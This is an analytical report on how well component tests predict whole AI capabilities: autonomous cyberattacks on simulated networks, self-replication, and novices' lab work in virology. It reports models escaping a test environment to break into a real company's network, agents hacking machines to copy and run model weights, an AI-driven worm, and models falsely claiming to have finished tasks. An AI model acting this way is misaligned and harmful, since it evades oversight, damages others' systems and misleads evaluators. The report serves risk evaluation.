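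The challenge score is a poor predictor of the range result. If every step were as hard as an expert challenge and Mythos had one try at each, multiplying its success rates across the steps would give about one finished run in 24,000. Most of the steps must be much easier than an expert challenge, or Mythos must recover from many failures.

Other isolated tasks would instead have led a forecaster to overestimate how well models carry out complete attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a set of self-contained tasks that test cyber skills. Mythos completed the six longest, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. Yet a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in only 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos on the six long tasks but finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 runs.

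### What a constant success rate would predict

The step counts allow a better test, since they come from the range itself. Suppose a model completes each step with the same probability *p*, has one try at each, and stops at the first failure. The chance that it completes at least *k* steps is $p^k$, so its average number of completed steps is

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

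Both models got further on average than a constant *p* would suggest, given how seldom they finished. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which requires a *p* of about 95.3%. A model with that rate would finish 22% of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none. Mythos finished three runs in ten, which corresponds to a *p* of 96.3% and an average of 18 steps, but it averaged 22. A model that averaged 22 steps at a constant *p* would finish 46% of its runs.

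Ten runs are too few to be conclusive. A model with a 22% chance of finishing each run would fail all ten about 9% of the time. A model with a 46% chance would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The unfinished runs, however, support the same conclusion. Mythos's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. If the chance of failure were the same at every step, runs would start failing at the first step, and the unfinished ones would average only 12 to 14 steps.

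A single hard step could produce this pattern. If 31 of the steps succeed 99.5% of the time and the 20th succeeds 35% of the time, a model finishes 30% of its runs and averages 22 steps, as Mythos did. Several moderately hard steps could also produce it.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, gives stronger evidence that steps differ in difficulty. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it has only seven steps. If every step were equally likely to succeed, a model that finishes 32 steps 60% of the time should finish seven 89% of the time. The newer Mythos finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier version never did. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Even if the newer version's true finishing rate on The Last Ones were only 30%, the same assumption predicts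 that it would finish Cooling Tower 77% of the time, and three or fewer finishes in ten runs would have about a 1-in-500 chance.

The number of steps is a weak guide to how hard an attack is, because it depends on what the range's designers count as a step. Evaluators can also wrongly conclude from a failure that a model lacks a skill that was never tested. The earlier Mythos got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computer systems, so AISI warns that the result does not show that the model is bad at attacking industrial ones.

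The range also differs from the constant-rate model because it allows retries. After failing a step, the AI model can keep trying until it uses up its budget of 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of text it reads and writes. It therefore almost always completes the easy steps eventually, and unfinished runs tend to stop at steps where trying again doesn't help.

More tokens do not always get a model past such steps. The earlier Mythos was still making progress when it reached the token limit. But McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer version levelled off before the limit, with a high average number of steps completed but fewer than all 32. Something other than a lack of tokens must therefore have stopped many of its unfinished runs. If a model that has misread a situation keeps acting on the same misreading,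 retries help less than independent attempts would.

McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Evaluators who stop before that point will underestimate the component skills as well as the ability to complete whole attacks. Newer models solved more challenges and solved them more consistently, and both gains were largest on the hardest challenges.

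### Long chains of easy steps

A long attack can fail even when none of its steps is hard. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied chains of easy steps that required no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

If accuracy per step is constant and a model never corrects a mistake, the number of steps *H* at which its success rate falls to *s* is

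$$H = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

With *s* at 50%, raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the chain from 69 steps to 693. A small gain on a test of one step can therefore make it feasible to complete attacks ten times as long.

The models' accuracy did not stay constant, though. Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in the main experiment, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further with more errors in the record, which suggests that models copy the error rate of their earlier answers. Larger models were no less prone to this.

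Models that reason before answering did not show the effect, and they completed much longer chains of steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

A later experiment shows that a step can get harder because more steps follow it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, on a chain of small calculations in which each result feeds the next. The model got all the steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but got those same 24 right in only 573 when they began a chain of 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A component test with a short, tidy prompt may therefore overstate how reliably a model uses a skill in the middle of a long attack.

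Data on realistic software tasks suggest the opposite trend. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, bases the change of mind mentioned earlier on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted success rates with the curve

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *λ* sets the overall scale. A *k* of 1 means a constant risk of failure, and a lower *k* means the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If a model completes a task half the time, its predicted success rate on a task twice as long is 25% with a constant risk, 35% with a *k* of 0.6, and 41% with a *k* of 0.37.

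As noted earlier, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Repeated runs on one range avoid that problem because every run uses the same task, but the result may reflect the peculiarities of that task. A hacking agent also gets feedback, such as an error message after a failed login, whereas the running-total experiment gave no sign that a total was wrong. For both reasons, nobody can apply a failure rate from artificial chains to attacks on a network.

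### Small gains in skill, large gains in attacks

The most direct comparison of component skills with complete attacks comes from the security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test two of its models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success on single-skill challenges in three areas and on scenarios in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
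|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation (single skills) | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses (single skills) | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (single skills) | 51% | 52% |
| The three scores multiplied | 41% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Success on the scenarios more than doubled, although two of the component scores were already near their maximum and the third hardly changed. Compounding could explain this. In a 20-step chain without retries, raising the success rate per step from 85% to 99% raises the share of complete runs from 4% to 82%. Better planning and recovery from mistakes could also explain it, since the scenarios test both and the single challenges mostly don't.

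As in the toy model of sudden arrival, small differences between high component scores matter a great deal. Over 50 steps, a model that succeeds 97% of the time at each step would finish 22% of its runs, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would finish 95%. A perfect score on Irregular's set cannot distinguish these two models because the set contains only 22 challenges.

Evasion, the ability to avoid detection, is the closest thing here to a missing component. GPT-6 Astra failed almost half of its evasion attempts but succeeded on 59% of the scenarios, more than the product of its three scores. The scenarios evidently don't all require evasion as difficult as the challenges do, and an evaluator who ruled out complete attacks because of the weak evasion score would have been wrong.

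Evaluators also struggle to predict which attacks a model will find difficult. Irregular's third set of tests uses real software and hardware, and its challenges are sorted by expected difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra did best on the easy ones, at 63%, but solved more of the hard ones (39%) than of the medium ones (30%). Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, above hard.

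### A network with no planted way in

The designers of The Last Ones built in a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberate route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

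GPT-5.6 Sol passed 94% and 85% of the attempts in two of the three areas of Irregular's skill tests, yet it never completed the attack. GPT-6 Astra scored somewhat higher on the skill tests and completed the attack every time. The older model's high component scores did not predict how far it was from finishing the attack, or how quickly the next model would close the gap.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The two models can still be distinguished by time and cost, but no longer by success rate. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as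 low as 78%.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking turned off, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model internal access that AISI had not intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the comparison between the models is still fair, but they beat an easier network than AISI had designed. Because there were no defenders, the range also barely tests evasion, GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill.

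An incident in July 2026 shows that AI can carry out complete attacks outside simulations. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consulting firm Booz Allen, states that an AI model found previously unknown weaknesses, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One incident doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed, because nobody has a count of the failed attempts.

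The incident also did not involve GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model can reach that level in either of two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, which is a component of many attacks. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Because either is enough, the definition does not depend on one ability coming before the other. According to Constantin, AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level.

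### What a harness added

Booz Allen ranked 18 American and Chinese models by how well they could attack a live network. Half of each model's score came from a component skill, finding weaknesses in software without seeing its source code. The other half came from how far the model got through a seven-stage intrusion, both with and without a stolen employee login. The firm scored the intrusion half from the network's records instead of the models' claims.

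Claude Mythos came first with 80 points out of 100. Three other models took full control of the network in some form, but only Mythos did so without the login. Seventeen of the 18 models at least broke in.

On the component test, every model scored near the top when Booz Allen had planted the weakness in a small piece of code, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. That test could not have separated Mythos from the model that came last with 4 points. Testing with a real flaw in a large program was too hard to separate the nine leading models that tried it, since all of them scored zero. Only one of the 18 models failed to break into the network, so at least eight of those nine broke in. Discovering a new flaw in real software was therefore not necessary for breaking in, although it might be for a network without known weaknesses.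 The zero for Mythos is doubtful, because the same passage of the report credits Mythos with understanding the flaw well enough to exploit it.

The models had to issue commands one at a time, without tools or supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th under these conditions, with 13 points, but when Booz Allen then gave it a harness, its performance rivalled that of Mythos. Its unaided score understated how close it was to a complete attack, because the missing part was software that an attacker could write or buy.

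The harness connected Sonnet 5 to hacking tools, kept it on task and helped it recover from failures. The tools may have replaced component skills that the model lacked, or the rest of the harness may have let it combine skills it already had. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but testing the model with the tools alone would.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in alarming results. It published the *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. The firm claims that its methods cut attackers' success by more than 95%, but The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified this. The harness result fits the earlier evidence from harmless tasks, but it rests on one model. The firm had not tried Chinese or openly available models with well-tuned harnesses. The index has since grown to cover 30 models.

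### People attacking with AI help

A model that can't complete an attack might still help a person complete one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this uplift, run for AISI by researchers most of whom were at the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges. Half could use AI models, the newest of which was GPT-5.

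Participants worked through three complete attack chains, each divided into questions. AI helped novices most with the first questions. Most of the estimated effects of AI on completing a chain were statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

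A study that measured only the opening questions would have overstated how much AI helped with a whole attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the models gave novices basic skills and the motivation to continue, without making them much better at every later step. AI may still have helped with the harder chains, but nearly everyone failed them, so the trial could not have detected a moderate improvement.

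The trial probably understated what a determined attacker could gain, for two further reasons. Half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, but an attacker using a model without safeguards would not face refusals. Participants also had to carry out the attack themselves, with the model as an adviser. Three months after the trial ended, Mythos completed a range without human help. Once a model can do that, a novice's lack of skill at the intermediate steps matters much less, and the results for people assisted by older models are a poor guide to the danger.

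### How much warning the challenges gave

In AISI's tests, models began to solve expert-level challenges no earlier than April 2025, and Mythos completed a full simulated attack, The Last Ones, in April 2026. An alarm raised when a model first solved one of those challenges would have given at most about a year's warning of a complete attack.

A higher threshold would have given much less warning. In a later AISI comparison reported by the news site gentic.news, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert challenges, Mythos 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and finished none of its ten runs on The Last Ones. An alarm set at 50% would therefore have gone off at least a month before Mythos appeared. An alarm set at 60% might have gone off only with Mythos, the first model to complete the whole attack.

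Low thresholds, however, can lead developers to restrict models too early. A model might solve a single expert challenge because the item was easy or the attempt was lucky. A developer who restricted every model that solved one would have been doing so for a year before any of them could finish this range.

The next, harder range took models less time to solve. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run about seven months after a model first completed The Last Ones. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) had reported in July that models were outpacing tests of isolated hacking tasks. If a harder test takes nearly as long to build as models take to become able to pass it, evaluators may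 have no working end-to-end test when they most need one.

The delay between models solving isolated hacking challenges and completing an attack on a simulated network can also shrink as progress speeds up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of isolated hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If going from isolated challenges to a complete attack requires a fixed number of doublings in task length, a 12-month delay at the slower pace becomes about 7 months at the faster one.

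The estimate of a year also depends on the choice of complete attack. Models would have completed a smaller range earlier, and might have taken longer to complete one with active defenders. The break-in at Hugging Face came only about three months after a model first completed a range, so an organisation that waited for that result before improving its defences would have had about three months to do so.

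## The parts of self-replication and self-replication itself

An AI model replicates itself when it sets up a working copy on another computer without human help. Such copies would be hard to stop, because switching one off would leave the others running. Researchers tested the parts of this task about a year before anyone reported a model breaking into a computer and copying itself there.

*RepliBench*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2025, tests the parts of self-replication. AISI chose these parts with a modified form of *fault tree analysis*, which engineers use to work out how an accident could happen. Engineers write the accident at the top, list its possible causes, and break down each cause in the same way until they reach events they can measure. They join causes with an AND if the accident requires all of them, and with an OR if any one is enough.

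With self-replication at the top of the tree, AISI identified four abilities that a model would need:

- **Obtaining weights.** The model extracts a copy of its own parameters, also called *weights*, from wherever its developer keeps them.
- **Obtaining resources.** It acquires the money or computing power to run new copies.
- **Replicating onto compute.** It gets a copy running on a new machine.
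- **Persistence.** It keeps its access to that machine and stays out of human control for long periods.

These parts break down further into 20 families of tasks. In one, the model opens an account with a company that rents out computers. In another, it has to pass an identity check like those banks use. In one of the hardest, it has to set up copies of itself across a network, and those copies must be able to make copies of their own.

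The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, meaning it was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it passed that threshold in 9 families. Every model failed the identity check. Models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past realistic protections on the weights.

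AISI concluded that, for the threat it had modelled, a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate itself. But it wrote that it was "not claiming that success on all component tasks guarantees end-to-end replication capability".

### What one success in ten attempts is worth

A pass@10 of 50% sounds like half of an ability, but the chance of success on a single attempt can be much lower. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

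$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.5^{1/10} \approx 6.7\%$$

A model with this success rate on each of four parts would complete all four about 0.002% of the time if it had one try at each. If it had ten tries at each part and could reliably tell when one had worked, it would complete all four 6% of the time.

| pass@10 on each part | Success rate per attempt | Four parts, one try each | Four parts, up to ten tries each |
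|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 0.002% | 6% |
| 90% | 21% | 0.18% | 66% |
| 99% | 37% | 1.9% | 96% |

The 6.7% is a minimum because the calculation assumes that all tasks in a family are equally hard. A model that always solves half of a family's tasks and never solves the rest also has an average pass@10 of 50%, but its average success rate on a single attempt is 50%, not 6.7%. The published score is compatible with either rate, yet four rates of 50% multiply to 6%, about 3,000 times the product of four rates of 6.7%.

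A model also may not get ten tries at every part. It can repeat a failed software installation, but a failed attempt to steal weights may alert the developer and end the effort. If a model has a 6.7% chance of success per attempt on each of four parts, and gets ten tries at three of them but only one at the fourth, it completes all four 0.8% of the time.

### Failures that did not come from inability

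Some failures in these tests had causes other than a lack of skill. AISI saw some models report that they had finished a task when they had done nothing. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped subtasks that seemed unethical. Some stopped early or handed in incomplete work, despite instructions not to.

Repeated attempts partly correct for refusals if a model refuses only sometimes. A model that always refuses scores zero however many attempts it gets, and an evaluator who counted those refusals as inability would wrongly rule out the ability.

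The models failed the identity checks because they forged crude documents, often by trying to draw them with simple graphics code. AISI expected scores to rise substantially with better image generators, some of which came out soon after its tests. The failures were therefore partly due to a missing tool, which a harness can supply.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows that scores on the parts rose. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on average, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Because these are averages on a subset, they can't be compared with the earlier count of 15 families. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at getting copies running and keeping access to them. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where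 they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI had seen no model try to replicate without being told to.

### Copying to a machine within reach

A month before *RepliBench* appeared, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported complete self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested 32 AI systems ten times each, and 11 succeeded at least once. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters and succeeded in 10% of trials, while one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%.

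Their definition explains much of the difference. It requires a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original, on a device the system can already access. To make one, the system has to move its files, install what is missing and start both the model and its harness. But it does not have to break in anywhere, pay for anything or survive an attempt to remove it. The models were also open ones, so nobody was guarding their weights.

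Pan and colleagues contrast their result with tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leading models could do only a few of the subtasks of replication. Those models ranked well above the ones that succeeded in Pan and colleagues' tests. The difference may be due to elicitation. Pan and colleagues' harness made the model list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead, while the companies had published little about their own harnesses. Copying to an accessible device may also be easier than some of the companies' subtasks. Nobody ran the same models on both sets of tasks, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

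Other studies use definitions that are at least as loose. *SOCK* (2025) grades replication by level, and its lowest levels include making a copy on the same machine. Its eight models succeeded in 65% of model-task combinations. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), agents manage a service on a group of computers and can start another copy of themselves when they judge that the service needs it. They already have access to the resources, so the experiment mainly shows when an agent chooses to replicate.

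### Breaking in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit Palisade Research set a harder task. They told an agent to break into a second computer running a deliberately vulnerable web application, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. They note that nobody had tested *RepliBench*'s parts together in a single run.

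Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), excluding four in which it refused. It copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had placed on the first computer. This was not strictly self-replication, but Opus had no access to its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on its servers. Open models did copy themselves, but less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with each copy breaking into the next machine.

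Air and colleagues recorded how far every run got, which shows where each generation of Claude failed:

| Share of runs that reached each stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights to it | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the software that runs the model | 11% | 70% | 94% |
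| Got an answer from the copy | 6% | 16% | 81% |

On these easy targets, a test of hacking alone would not have distinguished a model that completed the whole task 6% of the time from one that completed it 81% of the time. The obstacle was getting a copy to run. AISI's component scores were also low on this step in 2025, so they correctly identified a step that limited the whole task.

They would not have shown how fast the limit would disappear. Opus 4.5 already started the software in 70% of runs but seldom got an answer from the copy. Among runs that reached this last stage, the success rate rose from 23% with Opus 4.5 to 85% with Opus 4.6, which came out three months later. That improvement alone would have raised Opus 4.5's overall success rate from 16% to about 60%.

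The open models failed in many runs when one agent had to hand the task to another. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs, but the second agent, which was meant to do the copying, started work in only 15 of them. Air and colleagues attribute most later failures to agents running out of room in their prompts or to file transfers timing out, so a better harness might raise the success rates without any change to the model.

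Refusals affected these results too, as GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. It succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it cooperated and in 15% of all runs. The 33% figure is the better measure of what the model can do, though 15% is closer to what someone using the public version with the same instructions could expect.

### Objections about size and realism

Several outside experts thought the experiment was less alarming than it sounded. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described it in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. The weights took up about 119 gigabytes, and experts said that moving so much data across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. Watkins also said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too much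 computing power. The security expert O'Reilly noted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the researchers had planted the flaws, and knew of no case outside a laboratory in which malware had spread copies of a language model.

Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had no defences and stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, the agent would have to find a vulnerable server with enough *GPUs*, the processors that run AI models, and the researchers think this search would probably be the main bottleneck.

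They are less worried about detection. Companies that work with AI often move large models around, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the typical company needs 10 days to discover an intrusion. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 10-day figure covers all intrusions, including ones designed to stay hidden, and a transfer of 119 gigabytes to a server that has never run an AI model should be easier to notice.

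The planted flaws matter less than they did in May 2026 because newer models have broken into much better protected simulated networks, and one has escaped a test environment and entered a real company's network. Size is still a serious obstacle for the most powerful models, but a model does not have to be that powerful to replicate itself.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) considered models small enough to run on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole task in simplified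 tests, which left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling over a period of days. Even at three days per doubling, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. The forecast assumes that the ability to combine steps will improve as steadily as before, but the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 suggests that this ability can also arrive suddenly.

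### A route with no payment and no identity check

Agents in Air and colleagues' experiment did not have to rent a computer, so they needed no money, account or identity check. The experiment therefore did not test the skill that every model had failed in *RepliBench*.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A *worm* is a program that spreads by copying itself between computers. Theirs used an open language model to work out how to attack each machine, and was designed to run that model on the machines it captured. Since the victims' machines supply the computing power, each new infection costs the attacker nothing. In 15 runs of one week each, on a closed network of 33 simulated machines, the worm took control of an average of 23 and copied itself to 20 of them.

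The worm did this with unreliable parts. It took over a machine in 44% of attempts and copied itself to 88% of the machines it took over, so about 39% of attempts produced a new copy. Retries by other copies raised the share of machines reached to 62%. If all machines had been equally difficult, ten independent attempts at each would have reached 99% of them. Some machines must therefore have been much harder than the rest, as were some steps of the simulated network attacks.

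The harness again supplied skills that the model lacked. The model kept making errors when it installed its own software, so Guan and colleagues wrote tools to handle most of that work, and the 88% depends on them. The worm could also read public security notices during an attack, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws became public after its model's training ended. A test limited to information from the model's training would have missed this ability, as Barnett and Thiergart warned.

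The experiment also has gaps. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. In the main runs, the copies also relied on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine and launched a copy there in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence that a worm can run entirely on stolen computing power therefore comes from two experiments rather than one continuous run.

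Among the possible reasons for success at a whole task despite a failed part, this is the clearest example of another route. In a fault tree, the mistake would be to leave out a branch of an OR. Let *W* be the chance of obtaining the weights, *D* the chance of getting a copy running and *K* the chance of keeping it running. If a model can either buy computing power, with probability *b*, or steal it, with probability *s*, and all of these are independent, its chance of replicating is

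$$P = W \times \left[1-(1-b)(1-s)\right] \times D \times K$$

Suppose *W*, *D* and *K* are each 80%, the model can never buy computing power because it always fails the identity check, and theft works half the time. The chance of replicating is then 26%, but an evaluator whose tree included only buying would put it at zero. If the model later learns to pass identity checks and can buy computing power half the time, the chance rises to 38%. Failing the identity check therefore lowers the risk of replication but doesn't rule it out.

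Theft is a familiar route, since ordinary computer worms have always spread on machines that their creators don't pay for. AISI's general description of the ability, acquiring "the money or compute needed", covers theft, but its example tasks, opening a cloud account and passing an identity check, test only the route that involves paying. Broad components are more likely to be necessary, because every copy needs a machine to run on, but they are too vague to test directly. Evaluators have to test concrete tasks instead, and each of those may be necessary on only one route. When a model could reach an ability by any of several routes, evaluators can rule it out only by showing that the model fails at all of them.

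Agents also got around expected steps in other ways. In some successful runs in Air and colleagues' experiment, the agent downloaded the open model's weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first computer, although nobody had suggested it. An agent would have to extract guarded weights to replicate a model like Claude, but not one that anyone can download. The researchers also listed logging in to the target as a step. On the second target in the chain, only 90 of 114 runs logged in, but 107 gained full control, because the flaw there let agents take over without a login. The login was therefore unnecessary in at least 17 runs, even though the researchers who listed it had designed the target themselves.

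### How the definition changes the order

Whether self-replication came before or after its parts depends on what counts as self-replication.

| What counts as self-replication | Best evidence | Requires payment or an identity check |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy on a device already within reach | 11 of 32 systems (Pan and colleagues, March 2025) | No |
| A running copy on a machine the agent broke into | 33% for Qwen3.6-27B copying itself, 81% for Opus 4.6 copying another model (Air and colleagues, May 2026) | No |
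| Copies that keep spreading through captured machines | 20 of 33 machines on average (Guan and colleagues, June 2026) | No |
| Copies that pay for their own computers and survive efforts to remove them | None of these studies shows it | Usually |

By the loosest definition of self-replication, models could replicate before they had mastered all the component skills. Open models were copying themselves in March 2025, and a month later AISI reported that leading models failed the identity check and struggled to set up lasting copies. Pan and colleagues announced that AI systems could replicate, while AISI wrote in December that they were unlikely to manage it in the real world. Both could be right, because they meant different things by replication.

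If self-replication includes breaking into computers, at least two of the component skills came before the full ability. Models took over easy targets long before they could reliably finish the task, and they finished it once they had become good at getting a copy to run. Passing identity checks isn't part of this sequence, because breaking in doesn't require it.

AI models have demonstrated many of the component skills of self-replication, but not self-replication itself by the strictest definition. Persistence is the least certain component. Air and colleagues ended their chain of replication after three new copies, and nobody tried to find and remove the copies in their experiment or in Guan and colleagues'. A model that replicated onto stolen computers could avoid paying for them, but it would still have to survive the owners' attempts to take them back.

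Developers also have to choose a definition of self-replication for their safety policies, and some no longer rely on this ability at all. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first required stricter safeguards if a model could replicate autonomously. The company downgraded this ability to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed the task in Palisade's tests, neither company's policy treated the ability alone as a reason to delay a model or strengthen its safeguards.

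## Virology tests and the work of novices in a laboratory

In most of the hacking and self-replication tests, the model did the whole task itself. A language model can't do the physical work of making a virus in a laboratory. That composite task combines the model's knowledge with a person's manual skill, judgement and time, so a test of the model alone covers only part of it.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of this and similar tests. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones, so a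 random guess is right at most one time in 16. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22%, so a model can outscore most of them and still get many questions wrong.

The test leaves out everything that happens before and after the question. Someone in a laboratory has to notice that an experiment has gone wrong, decide which details matter, describe them, judge the answer and act on it. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer.

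Companies could use such tests to help rule out danger only while models scored below experts. When models began to outscore experts, it was still unknown whether a novice using such a model could do the laboratory work.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The research nonprofit Active Site studied this question in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters turned off.

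Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The participants' five tasks were micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production (making a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself) and RNA quantification (measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains). The researchers treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core tasks because together they model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

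Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
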